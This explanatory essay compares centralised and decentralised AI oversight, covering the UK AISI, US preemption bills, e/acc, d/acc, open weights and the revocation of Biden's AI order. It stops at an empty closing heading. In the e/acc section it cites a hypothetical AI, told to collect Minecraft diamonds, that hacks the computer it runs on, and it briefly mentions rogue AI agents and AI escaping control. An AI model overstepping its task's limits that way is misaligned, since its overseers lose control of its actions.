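# Centralised or decentralised oversight of AI: the movements, the arguments and the alternative designs

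## What can be centralised, and what national AI coordination consists of

Under centralised oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), one institution makes the rules, tests AI systems and enforces compliance within a territory. Decentralisation moves one or more of those powers to several institutions that can decide independently. The choice became practical in November 2023, when the United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) to assess the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

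Some people want to give these national bodies legal powers, or want a single national project to build the most advanced systems. Others would close the bodies, or hand their work to states, private auditors, companies and users. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Whether such a bill "centralises" AI oversight depends on which power is meant, and people on both sides often don't specify.

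### A matter of degree

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which a single institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues or technologies. They had international bodies in mind, but the definition works just as well for one country. On this spectrum, world trade is near the centralised end because the World Trade Organization covers most of it, while environmental governance, with its hundreds of overlapping agreements, is far towards the decentralised end. Cihon and colleagues compared the records of several such regimes and concluded that the merits of centralising depend heavily on how well governments design the central body.

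The phrase "a set of AI issues" allows for an institution that has complete authority over a narrow set and none outside it. Cihon and colleagues mention AI-enabled cyberwarfare and large-scale computing hardware as two possible remits.

In the same literature, fragmentation means a patchwork of institutions that work on one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Polycentric governance means a system of several partly independent centres that check one another under some shared rules. Its defenders, who draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, value it because different centres can try different policies and learn from the results. The same group of agencies might be called either, depending on how much they share and whether the speaker approves of them. Cihon and colleagues concede that the vocabulary is loaded, because "decentralisation" appeals to some people while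 "fragmentation" sounds like a fault.

### Four powers, at four levels

Most people use "centralised AI oversight" to mean centralising the power to make rules and punish breaches. In the United States, the states hold much of this power. An industry analysis cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

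Testing models and collecting information about incidents is a separate power, since a body can know a lot about a model without having authority over it. AISI, for example, examines new models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot legally compel a company to share one and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. A body can also have authority without doing the testing itself. Under two of the three bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would hold the authority and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

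The building of frontier models can also be centralised. Several competing companies build them now. A single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would concentrate that work in one place. This would not determine who makes the rules, because the project might answer to a separate regulator, to the head of government or in practice to nobody.

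The last power is control over access to a model's weights and to compute. Weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run it. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse a user or withdraw the model, but it gives up that control if it publishes them as an open-weight model, because anyone can then download, run and modify a copy. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese developers who release weights usually keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can use the model but can't reproduce it.

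A government can also control access to AI models. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the weights of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, though four had passed the one for size. The proposal may restrict less than it first appears to, because technology already in the public domain would be exempt and open-source exports could receive automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

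Keeping a model's weights private delays wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

A firm, a state, a nation or an international body can hold each of these powers. For example, a firm can keep its own log of incidents. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 bill, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. A national agency could collect the same reports, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree through the G20 that developers should report incidents quickly.

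However, the level of government that holds legal authority is not always the one with actual influence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, although the letter left Utah's legal powers unchanged.

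A power can be national without being centralised in any useful sense, because it can be spread across many national bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine parts of the US federal government with some role in frontier AI, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models. The paper finds that none is clearly responsible for either evaluation or decisions about release.

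### Decentralisation, deregulation, privatisation, abolition

Someone who promises to "decentralise" AI oversight may be proposing any of four acts. To distinguish them, suppose that the law requires a national office to test every frontier model before release.

If the legislature lets five regional offices each run the test and reach their own verdict, it has decentralised the power. If it repeals the obligation to pass the test, it has deregulated, regardless of who administered the rule. If it tells developers to hire a private laboratory, it has privatised the testing but kept the rule. Privatised testing may still be concentrated, since one laboratory might win all the business. If the legislature closes the office, that is abolition, and the effect would depend on what else the law provided. If developers still had a duty to pass a test but no one was left to run it, releases might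 stop altogether, or everyone might ignore the duty.

Most real proposals can be sorted by how many bodies can decide the matter independently once the change takes effect, and by what a developer still has to do. The definition given by Cihon and colleagues covers only the number of bodies. That number does not determine how strict the rules are, since a country could have one very permissive regulator or thirty strict ones.

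### What a national system does

A national AI coordination system consists of the offices, orders, testing bodies and programmes a government uses to coordinate AI policy. It usually covers strategy, standards, model testing, incident reporting, enforcement and public compute. Britain's system has a respected testing body with little law behind it, while China's has a good deal of law but no comparable testing body.

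Strategy means setting aims and deciding which department does what. On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. China's government published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework sets out principles, lists risks and recommends measures, but it is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

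Standards turn those aims into requirements that engineers can check. 10 Downing Street says that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. In China, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of this work. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the committee's six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026 include the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

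The two countries differ most on model testing. AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget gave it a further £120 million. It still gets early access to models with developers' consent. OpenAI confirmed that AISI tested its GPT-6.2 Astra model before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. China also has evaluators. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs a safety evaluation programme, described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that includes senior figures such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to the Carnegie Endowment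 (2025). But Asia Society judges that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

Neither Britain nor China appears to have a full system for reporting AI incidents. Britain's pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but 10 Downing Street's list of covered organisations names essential services, data centres and IT providers, not AI developers. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats* reports that ministers have also promised to examine how "near miss" incidents can be reported, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* notes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. In China, the industry ministry's vulnerability database and the national cybersecurity emergency team both issued warnings in early 2026 about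 OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, according to AI Safety in China. The warnings told users about weaknesses in the product but did not oblige its developer to report failures.

China does far more enforcement. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls the Cyberspace Administration the country's lead AI regulator. Its main instrument for generative AI is the 2023 Interim Measures, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The agency shares the work of regulation with other bodies. Four bodies jointly issued the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025), and the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules on AI ethics review in April 2026. The British government,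 by contrast, has so far "asked" frontier AI companies to be transparent.

Public compute is processing power that a state pays for and shares out among researchers or companies. The budget items reported by Professional Security are similar but not quite public compute: £140 million more for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, and a planned set of tests for strategic data centres. China's draft export list covers technology leaving the country, including chip designs and computing clusters. It would therefore give the state influence over who abroad can obtain the means of producing compute, regardless of how much the state supplies at home.

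### Six proposals classified

The table applies the two questions to six measures that supporters or opponents often describe as centralising or decentralising AI.

| Measure | Power affected | Who holds it, before and after | What happens to developers' duties | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a federal testing body | Testing | From one public body to the developers and anyone they admit | No change if testing was voluntary | Abolition |
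| Federal ban on state AI laws | Rules | From fifty states and Congress to Congress alone | State duties end; federal ones may or may not replace them | Centralisation, and possibly deregulation |
| Open-weight release | Access to weights | From one company to anyone with suitable hardware | No change in law, but misuse is harder to police | Decentralisation of access, though not of building |
| Single national AGI project | Building, and the compute it uses | From several companies to one project | Depends on who oversees the project | Centralisation |
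| Mandatory private audits | Testing | From developers or public testers to private auditors | A new duty | Privatised testing under a central rule |
| White House task force | Strategy and coordination | From many agencies to the president's staff | None by itself | Centralisation within the executive |

If Britain closed AISI, its AI testing body, ministers would lose their early view of new models. Companies would not escape a legal duty to submit their models, because no such duty exists. The closure would decentralise oversight only if several other bodies obtained the same access, and it would not make companies grant it.

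The table's task force row describes an office that only coordinates, but real task forces may be given a more specific purpose. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order for an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A newer White House body, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This combines two rows of the table, since a central office gives the instruction and outside firms do the checking.

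### Why a federal ban divides people oddly

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It has two main forms. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. Suppose Utah had passed its rule that developers must report incidents within 15 days, while a neighbouring state had no rule. A federal floor with a longer deadline would let Utah keep its rule and would apply the federal deadline in the neighbouring state. A federal ceiling with the same longer deadline would override Utah's rule.

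Centralising authority over AI can either reduce or increase regulation. A bare federal ban on state AI laws would remove Utah's duty without replacing it, so only Congress could act and developers would owe less. A federal ceiling of five days would centralise authority just as much, but developers would owe more than Utah had required. A federal floor of 30 days would let Utah keep its 15-day deadline, give the neighbouring state a duty it never had, and leave both states free to go further.

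Congress has considered something like each of these. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, close to a bare ban, from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a shorter version in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, would have set a ceiling in three areas by barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan has since reworked the bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would now displace only state laws less stringent than its own terms, which makes it a floor.

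The two issues overlapped at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all three speakers wanted more oversight of AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard because, he argued, conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but opposed a three-year freeze on state action because AI changes too fast.

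Schruers was mostly concerned with the number of rulebooks, Butler with how strict they are, and Fiefia with who can respond when something new goes wrong. A single demanding federal law would address Butler's complaint and much of Schruers's, although Schruers also warned against safety rules that hold back development. It would do little to address Fiefia's concern if it stopped the states from making their own rules. The bare ban poses a different problem for anyone who distrusts both regulation and central authority, because it reduces regulation by increasing central authority.

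## Who wants AI decentralised, and what each group would change

Opponents of a single AI authority include a physicist who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, a cryptocurrency founder who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at nearly one in ten, some of the world's largest technology companies, and free-market policy institutes. Some want more companies to build models, others want anyone to be able to download one, and others mainly want to keep governments away from the hardware. They differ even more about the state's role. Some would leave it very little to do, while others would have it force companies to share their technology.

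### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that AI should advance as fast as possible without central control. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher according to the podcast Manifold, started the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He now runs Extropic, a company that designs AI chips.

The argument in the movement's 2022 founding notes starts from thermodynamics. When energy flows through matter, structures tend to form that capture and use up more of that energy. Living things and civilisations are such structures, and intelligence helps a civilisation find more energy. Verdon therefore believes that the growth of intelligence continues a tendency already present in physics, and that people should help it along.

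Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tendency in nature doesn't establish what people should want. Verdon's political claim doesn't depend on the physics, though. He thinks many competing firms will find better paths than any planner could. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, an unsigned account of his 2026 debate with Vitalik Buterin, he also argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it.

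E/acc would therefore have the state step back from AI development. This is mostly deregulation rather than decentralisation. It would remove obstacles for newcomers but give them no share of what the leading firms already have. If one company pulled far ahead, the only remedy would be more competition.

Verdon has not ruled out government action for ever. In a 2024 debate with Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, he accepted that policy and institutions should improve but thought it "far too early", according to a paraphrase in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the time had come. The post answers that people should slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft hacked the computer it was running on instead. The example isn't Verdon's, though the post suggests that he shared the general sentiment. People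 could at least observe such behaviour, and it looks less remote now that Britain is paying for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. He agrees with Verdon about most technology but disagrees about AI. His late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism" argued that technology has made people's lives so much better that delaying it does great harm, but that AI calls for unusual care. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, he explained that AI might turn out like the printing press, which angered many people but ended up empowering them, or like a new species that displaces a less capable one. He put the chance of a terrible outcome, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%, down from about 10% a year earlier, partly because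 progress had seemed slower than many people expected.

Some people with a similar estimate want a powerful body to control AI. Buterin doesn't, because he also takes seriously the risk of a world dictatorship that runs on AI. He told 80,000 Hours that putting all the power into one organisation would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape".

Buterin's alternative is d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", according to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies ahead of others. As an illustration, Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks at the start. This time, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus in the air, most buildings already have good filters, and any modern medical facility can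 make a vaccine from open instructions. The disease dies out even though nobody has the power to order a lockdown.

Defence and decentralisation support each other in this scheme. People who can easily protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler, but when attack is easy they either suffer repeated disasters or accept a protector who may never give up power.

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) defends the formula by considering what would happen without each of its three parts. Decentralised acceleration without a preference for defence might stop a small group from ruling everyone, but it would leave attack easy. Defence under central control makes the central authority itself a danger. His example is COVID-19, when the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne and governments had funded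 research that may have caused the outbreak (its origin is still disputed). Decentralised defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats on the slowdown, though he accepts that restraint has worked in particular cases, including nuclear non-proliferation.

The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that air filters and open vaccines are fine if there are fifty years to build them, but AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, someone would have to slow the dangerous technology down, and only strong regulation could do it.

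Buterin answered by considering which rules he would accept if time really were short. He started with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He rejected the complaint that it threatened open models, because so few of them reached the threshold. He objected instead that the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the time. DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model, cost only $6 million to train, and developers of newer models were shifting their spending from training models to running them. He also expected any safety law to exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster.

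He prefers liability, which lets people sue those whose use of AI harms them. If users are liable, they have a reason to choose AI that stays under human direction, and developers come under less pressure to close their models and monitor their customers. He concedes that armies and others above the law don't get sued. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would support a temporary worldwide cut in large-scale computing power. No other decentraliser has said as clearly what would follow if they were wrong about the danger.

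In his next major essay, "Balance of Power", published at the end of December 2025, he calls for the state to do more in normal times too. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he fears three centres of power: the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society, which he calls the "Big Mob". Automation and economies of scale now let each of them consolidate control much faster than before, and the old checks on them have broken down.

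Buterin proposes mandatory diffusion, which U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* explains as forcing closed systems to become open and interoperable. His examples include the European Union's rule that devices share a standard charging port, and bans on non-compete clauses, so that employees can take their know-how to a rival. He also recommends adversarial interoperability, which means building products that work with a dominant company's product without the company's permission.

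However, only a strong public authority could impose mandatory diffusion on the largest technology companies, and Buterin distrusts strong governments most of all. He writes, in a line quoted by Binance, that a government's power to ruin a person "far exceeds anything a corporation could do". Requiring every company to share would leave officials less discretion than letting them approve each model, so it may be the safer power to grant. But officials would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to share, which would give them back much of that discretion.

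### Where Buterin and Verdon disagree

Vitalik Buterin and Beff Jezos debated in March 2026 on a podcast run by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) summarises e/acc as wanting to go faster because progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as wanting to accelerate carefully for fear of losing control. The central question of the debate was whether anyone can steer acceleration.

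According to Coinlive, Buterin said that he didn't oppose AGI but thought it would be safer in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity can choose the eight-year path. Coinlive also reports that he worries about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. He worries more about permanent authoritarian control, because AI surveillance could close the gaps that let people escape or resist past dictatorships.

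Verdon's side is harder to reconstruct, because *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* mixes the debate with commentary. It attributes to him the view that decentralised safeguards may be too slow and fragmented to matter, and that pausing to build them could let less scrupulous developers pull ahead. It also includes the objection that a few companies make the chips and own the data centres on which frontier training depends, which blockchain voting would not change. It is unclear whether Verdon raised this objection himself.

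They agree that concentrated power is dangerous but disagree about whether fast competition prevents it. Buterin doubts that it does because, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2024, a small lead may widen if growth speeds up as AI improves. Suppose one developer's AI has a capability of 110 on some scale and a rival's has 100. If both double every year, they reach 880 and 800 after three years, and the leader is still 10% ahead. But suppose better AI also speeds up AI research, so that the amount by which capability multiplies each year is proportional to its current level, starting at 2.2 times for the leader and 2 times for the rival. After three years the leader has about 27,400 and the rival 12,800, a lead of more than two to one. In the worst case, a single breakthrough lets one developer find every later improvement first.

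Verdon's argument depends on growth looking more like the first case. The AI Security Institute's finding that open-weight models have moved closer to closed ones on cyber tasks gives him some support, but the institute measures the gap in months. If progress speeds up enough, a four-month gap could mean a larger difference in capability than a ten-month gap used to.

### Open models and plural AI

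Advocates of open models mainly want to change who can use and modify AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, fears that without open models a few companies will control the assistants through which most people get their information. He wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave research alone. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. That year Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told a US House committee that openness makes AI companies more accountable. Vincent Weisser's company, Prime Intellect, also wants to decentralise how models are built, by training them on computers in many different places.

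The largest companies have since joined them. On 24 July 2026, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese AI models, 25 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It calls for wider adoption of models that institutions can download and modify. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including venture capital firms, investment managers and defence companies.

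NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both have reason to want more organisations running their own models. Their support for open models is therefore weak evidence that releasing ever more capable weights is safe.

In *Plural AI*, a November interview, the writer and computer scientist Ramez Naam favours spreading AI capabilities widely and considers concentration of power the greatest risk (Naam, 2026). He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories of a government that routinely lied. He says people from such places often fear concentrated power far more than dispersed power.

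Naam's first premise is that AI belongs with information technologies such as the printing press and the mobile phone, not with nuclear weapons. He reads out a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI accepted that printing could spread useful books but concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam says the Pope was right to be afraid, but that the danger was to his own institution. The story is a good warning about the motives of censors, but it can't show that AI is like printing, which is the premise that people who fear AI dispute. Unlike a printed book, which does nothing until someone reads it, an AI agent can act by itself.

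Naam also sees no natural monopoly in language models, because customers can switch between them easily and they lack the network effects that locked people into particular operating systems. He thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much better than one, and that open weights "add on top of that". Plural AI is therefore compatible with companies keeping some models closed. He hopes developers will use one another's AIs to check their own. He also believes wide access helps defenders secure their systems, although he expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near term.

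When asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam said he would reconsider if he came to believe that a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is a real concession, because many AI safety researchers already believe it. But he doesn't say what observation would lead him to believe it, and "by itself" excludes a model that helped a small group of people kill millions. On that kind of misuse, he argues that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed controls themselves make totalitarianism more likely.

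Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026) reaches a similar position but leaves more room for precaution. The author argues that nobody, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. The blog post compares the search for perfect safety to McCarthyism and to the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. The spies and terrorists were real, but the responses took away too much liberty. The author still wants developers to train guardrails into models, and wants everyone to judge both risks and safeguards by evidence.

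### Networks without an owner

Blockchain-based AI networks try to decentralise compute. People connect their graphics processors to a shared network and receive digital tokens when others use the hardware, so customers do not have to rent from a large cloud company. Akash runs a marketplace for this kind of computing power, while Bittensor uses token rewards to coordinate the training and running of models.

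The founders of another network, Gonka, explained their reasoning in Fortune (2026). Their network handles inference, which means running models that already exist. They want it to make the largest cloud companies optional, so that no supplier can dictate who gets computing power or what people build with it. They don't expect it to beat those companies at their own business. Gonka's founders stand to benefit from this argument, but it is a modest one. A network can limit a cloud company's power over its customers without matching its size, provided that customers can really switch. Training frontier models on a decentralised network is a much harder problem.

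These projects need little from the state except permission to operate, but they need a way to govern themselves. Many blockchain networks give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, so a rich company could buy enough tokens to control the network that was supposed to check it. The distribution of votes is therefore a better guide to how decentralised a network is than the number of machines on it.

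### The right to compute

Right-to-compute laws limit the government's power to restrict private ownership and use of computers. Montana passed the first one in the United States in 2025. Under its Right to Compute Act, government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines computational resources to include software and algorithms as well as hardware. It also requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy.

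The wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. A Montana county that capped the size of private computing clusters out of general unease about AI would probably lose in court, but a rule aimed at a specific and serious danger could survive.

The law's reach is narrower than its name suggests. It binds only Montana and its local governments, so it could not stop Congress from licensing large training runs, and the state's own legislature can repeal it. It covers computing only for "lawful purposes", so it does not protect someone who uses a computer to commit fraud. It also doesn't provide any compute, so the same protection is worth far more to a company with a giant data centre than to a student with a laptop. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators,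 offers a version for other states to adopt.

### The free-market case

Free-market institutes oppose central direction of AI for reasons they would apply to almost any industry. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He wrote in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company and after reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in some of them.

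Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which products and technical methods will work, and that competition is how people find out. He says a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support, and politics would replace competition. He also fears for free speech, because AI is a communications technology. He would still tax and regulate AI companies, but through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

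This is a strong argument against government ownership but a weaker one against government testing. An office that checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't have to pick the best company or the best design. General law also tends to work after someone has been harmed and can sue or prosecute. Thierer's position would be much harder to defend if AI could cause harm too large for any court to repair.

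Thierer was also an early advocate of a federal moratorium on state AI laws. He would decentralise decisions about technology among firms but centralise the power to make law. This odd combination results from banning state laws without setting federal rules in their place.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, has lately focused more on what Congress can pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) observes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, while the president prefers a light touch and can veto their bills. He sees a chance to pass a light law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. His argument is about how much regulation to have, and a single federal agency could administer such a law.

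### The positions compared

| Position | What it would spread out | Role it leaves the state | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e/acc | Building, by removing barriers to competition | Very little for now; Verdon has called policy "far too early" | Fast competition that leaves one developer far ahead, or AI that escapes control |
| d/acc | Defensive technology, and access to closed systems | Liability, compulsory diffusion and, as a last resort, a pause | Short timelines, or dangers that defence can't match |
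| Open models | Access to weights | Regulating applications and leaving research alone | Serious harm that only released weights made possible |
| Plural AI | Building and access | Limited; Naam sees central control as a danger in itself | In Naam's words, a model that "by itself" poses a material extinction risk |
| Blockchain networks | Compute, mainly for running models | Permission to operate | Votes that end up with a few token holders |
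| Right to compute | Nothing directly; it protects existing owners | Restrictions that pass a strict legal test | Large clusters that prove dangerous before a state can show the need to act |
| Free-market institutes | Commercial and technical decisions | Broad taxes and general or light regulation | Harm too large or too sudden for general law to repair |

### The objection from the left

Most of these programmes would not change who owns the AI industry. Scott makes this complaint by comparing the open-weights letter, which seems to be a call for more AI, with *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of AI companies organised four days later. The second letter drew more than 1,300 signatures and called for the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development.

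Scott argues that open weights and government-backed management of the frontier fit together. Open weights would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life. Government-backed management could make a small circle of companies indispensable, because they would help define the dangers and write the rules. Everybody would then depend on AI, while a few companies would still control its most advanced forms.

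He is right that access is different from ownership. A hospital that downloads a model can run it without permission, but it can't make the next one and depends on a company continuing to release weights. Users depend in the same way on Chinese developers who publish weights but keep their training data and code private.

Naam's economic argument is a partial reply. A company has less power over customers who can leave cheaply, and a hospital that already holds a good model can turn down a better one if the price is too high. The owners keep their position, but they can do less with it. Sanders's plan would change ownership directly, but Thierer's warning applies to it, since a government with half the shares would be regulating companies whose profits it wanted. Buterin's mandatory diffusion comes closest to meeting Scott's objection without a public owner, because it would force companies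 to open systems they would rather keep closed. The companies that signed the open-weights letter called for wider adoption of open models, which is much easier for them to support.

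## How the United States took its national system apart and rebuilt part of it

Opponents of federal AI oversight got much of what they wanted in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Within a year and a half, his administration was asking developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The United States is therefore the best available example of what happens in practice when a country dismantles its national system of AI oversight. Several offices changed their names during this period, so the names are a poor guide to what the government could do.

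### What the 2023 order set up

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* opens by listing harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause, including fraud, disinformation, job losses and risks to national security. Its most important demand on developers was that they tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry.

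Government testing, by contrast, was voluntary. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to new models. Mike Masnick notes in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) that the institute's test results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after the model was on the market. The institute had no power to delay a release.

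Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm includes a16z crypto, objected even to this. According to Techdirt, Andreessen suggested that Biden's approach would impose "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by the communists and fascists of the last century. Both men backed Trump in 2024 and gave AI policy as a key reason. In their platform that year, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they claimed hindered innovation.

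### What the revocation ended, and what survived

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report large training runs. The administration still counts this as an achievement. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

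The testing institute stayed open because its access to models came from agreements with companies rather than from the reporting duty. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, it partnered with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. That June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name.

Its mandate changed too. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that CAISI largely concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Industry sources told The New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI. But on 5 May 2026 it announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and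 OpenAI.

The US centre for AI safety has lacked money and stable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Other staff have left too.

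The revocation was partly deregulation, since it removed a rule, but it did not decentralise oversight, because no other body gained the power to demand the information that developers no longer had to give. The proposals that were carried out removed powers but kept the testing centre. The administration had little need to abolish the centre, since no statute guaranteed its work, its budget or a permanent director. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader draft that he and Lori Trahan released the same month would have given the centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget.

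### Pre-release review comes back

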